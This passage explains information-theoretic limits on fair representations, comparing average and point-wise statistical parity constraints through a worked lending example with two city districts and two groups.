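A representation can reach the bound of H(Y|A) + ε if the outcome determines the group and r is at least H(X|A) + ε. With two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, this means that outcome and group are equivalent, so H(Y|A) is zero and Z can carry only ε bits about either. The bound is looser in ordinary cases, and in the mortgage example it allows about 0.81 bits about repayment at ε = 0. The paper also gives a tighter bound for exact parity, which for two groups and a yes-or-no outcome is H(Y) − Δ·H(A), where Δ is the difference in base rates. This bound is 0.66 bits in the mortgage example and agrees with the earlier result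 of Zhao, Dan and colleagues on the information lost under independence.

The constructions in the paper are based on separating a variable from the group. For example, a person's rank within their own group on a continuous test score is independent of the group, but rank and group together determine the score. To use up an allowance of ε, the designer can also reveal each person's group with probability ε/H(A). With two equal groups and ε = 0.1 bits, the designer reveals it for one person in ten. The designer can use A and Y as well as X, so these constructions show what is possible in principle for someone who already knows the outcomes.

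Under exact parity, a designer who sees only X may be unable to make any useful prediction. Suppose a lender knows only whether applicants live in the north or south of a city, with half in each, and that group 1 makes up 75% of applicants in the north and 25% in the south. If a mark derived from location changes the probability that an applicant lives in the north, it also changes the probability that the applicant belongs to group 1. A mark that is independent of the group must therefore be independent of location, which makes it useless for prediction. The same happens whenever the matrix of group probabilities for each value of X is invertible. Allowing the mark to carry a small amount of information about the group makes some prediction possible.

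### A limit for every single output

Revealing the group of one person in ten satisfies an average limit of 0.1 bits but gives those people no protection. Zamani, Özgür and Skoglund (2025), in *On Information Theoretic Fairness With A Bounded Point-Wise Statistical Parity Constraint*, therefore require every possible output z to satisfy

Σ [P(a|z) − P(a)]² / P(a) ≤ ε²,

where the sum runs over the groups. For two groups of equal size and ε = 0.1, no output may move the chance that someone belongs to group 1 outside the range from 45% to 55%. If group 1 makes up 10% of people, the range is 7% to 13%. A limit for every output also implies an average limit, because I(A;Z) can be at most ε² nats, but the reverse does not hold.

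The designer now sees only X. When ε is small, each output changes the probabilities only slightly, and mutual information is approximately a sum of squares of these changes. This turns a hard optimisation problem into a quadratic one. Its solution depends on a matrix that converts a change in the group probabilities into the corresponding change in the outcome probabilities. If σ, the matrix's largest singular value (the most it can stretch any change), is above 1 and the compression limit is not binding, a representation can carry about

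I(Y;Z) ≈ ½σ²ε² nats

about the outcome. The corresponding singular vector shows which way each output should move the probabilities.

In the example of the divided city, suppose that 90% of people in the north and 10% of people in the south repay their loans. At ε = 0.1, the best representation is a mark with two equally common values. One value raises the chance that someone lives in the north from 50% to 60%, and the other lowers it to 40%. The chance of belonging to group 1 then becomes 55% or 45%, and the chance of repayment becomes 58% or 42%. The mark carries 0.007 bits about the group and 0.018 bits about repayment. Knowing the location would give 0.53 bits about repayment, so the limit removes about 97% of that information.

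An average limit of the same 0.007 bits would allow slightly more information about repayment. The lender could learn the exact location of 3.8% of applicants and nothing about the rest, which gives 0.020 bits. But for those 3.8%, the chance of belonging to group 1 would be 75% or 25%, far outside the permitted range. In this case, protecting every applicant means giving up about a tenth of the small amount of information that the average limit allows.

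The approximation improves as ε falls, and Zamani and colleagues give explicit ranges of ε for which it is valid. Their method also assumes that the matrix of group probabilities is invertible, so X must have exactly as many possible values as there are groups. With two groups, the designer could distinguish only two kinds of applicant. Zamani and colleagues leave richer data to future work, so the theory helps explain how the two kinds of limit differ but is not yet a practical way to train a model.
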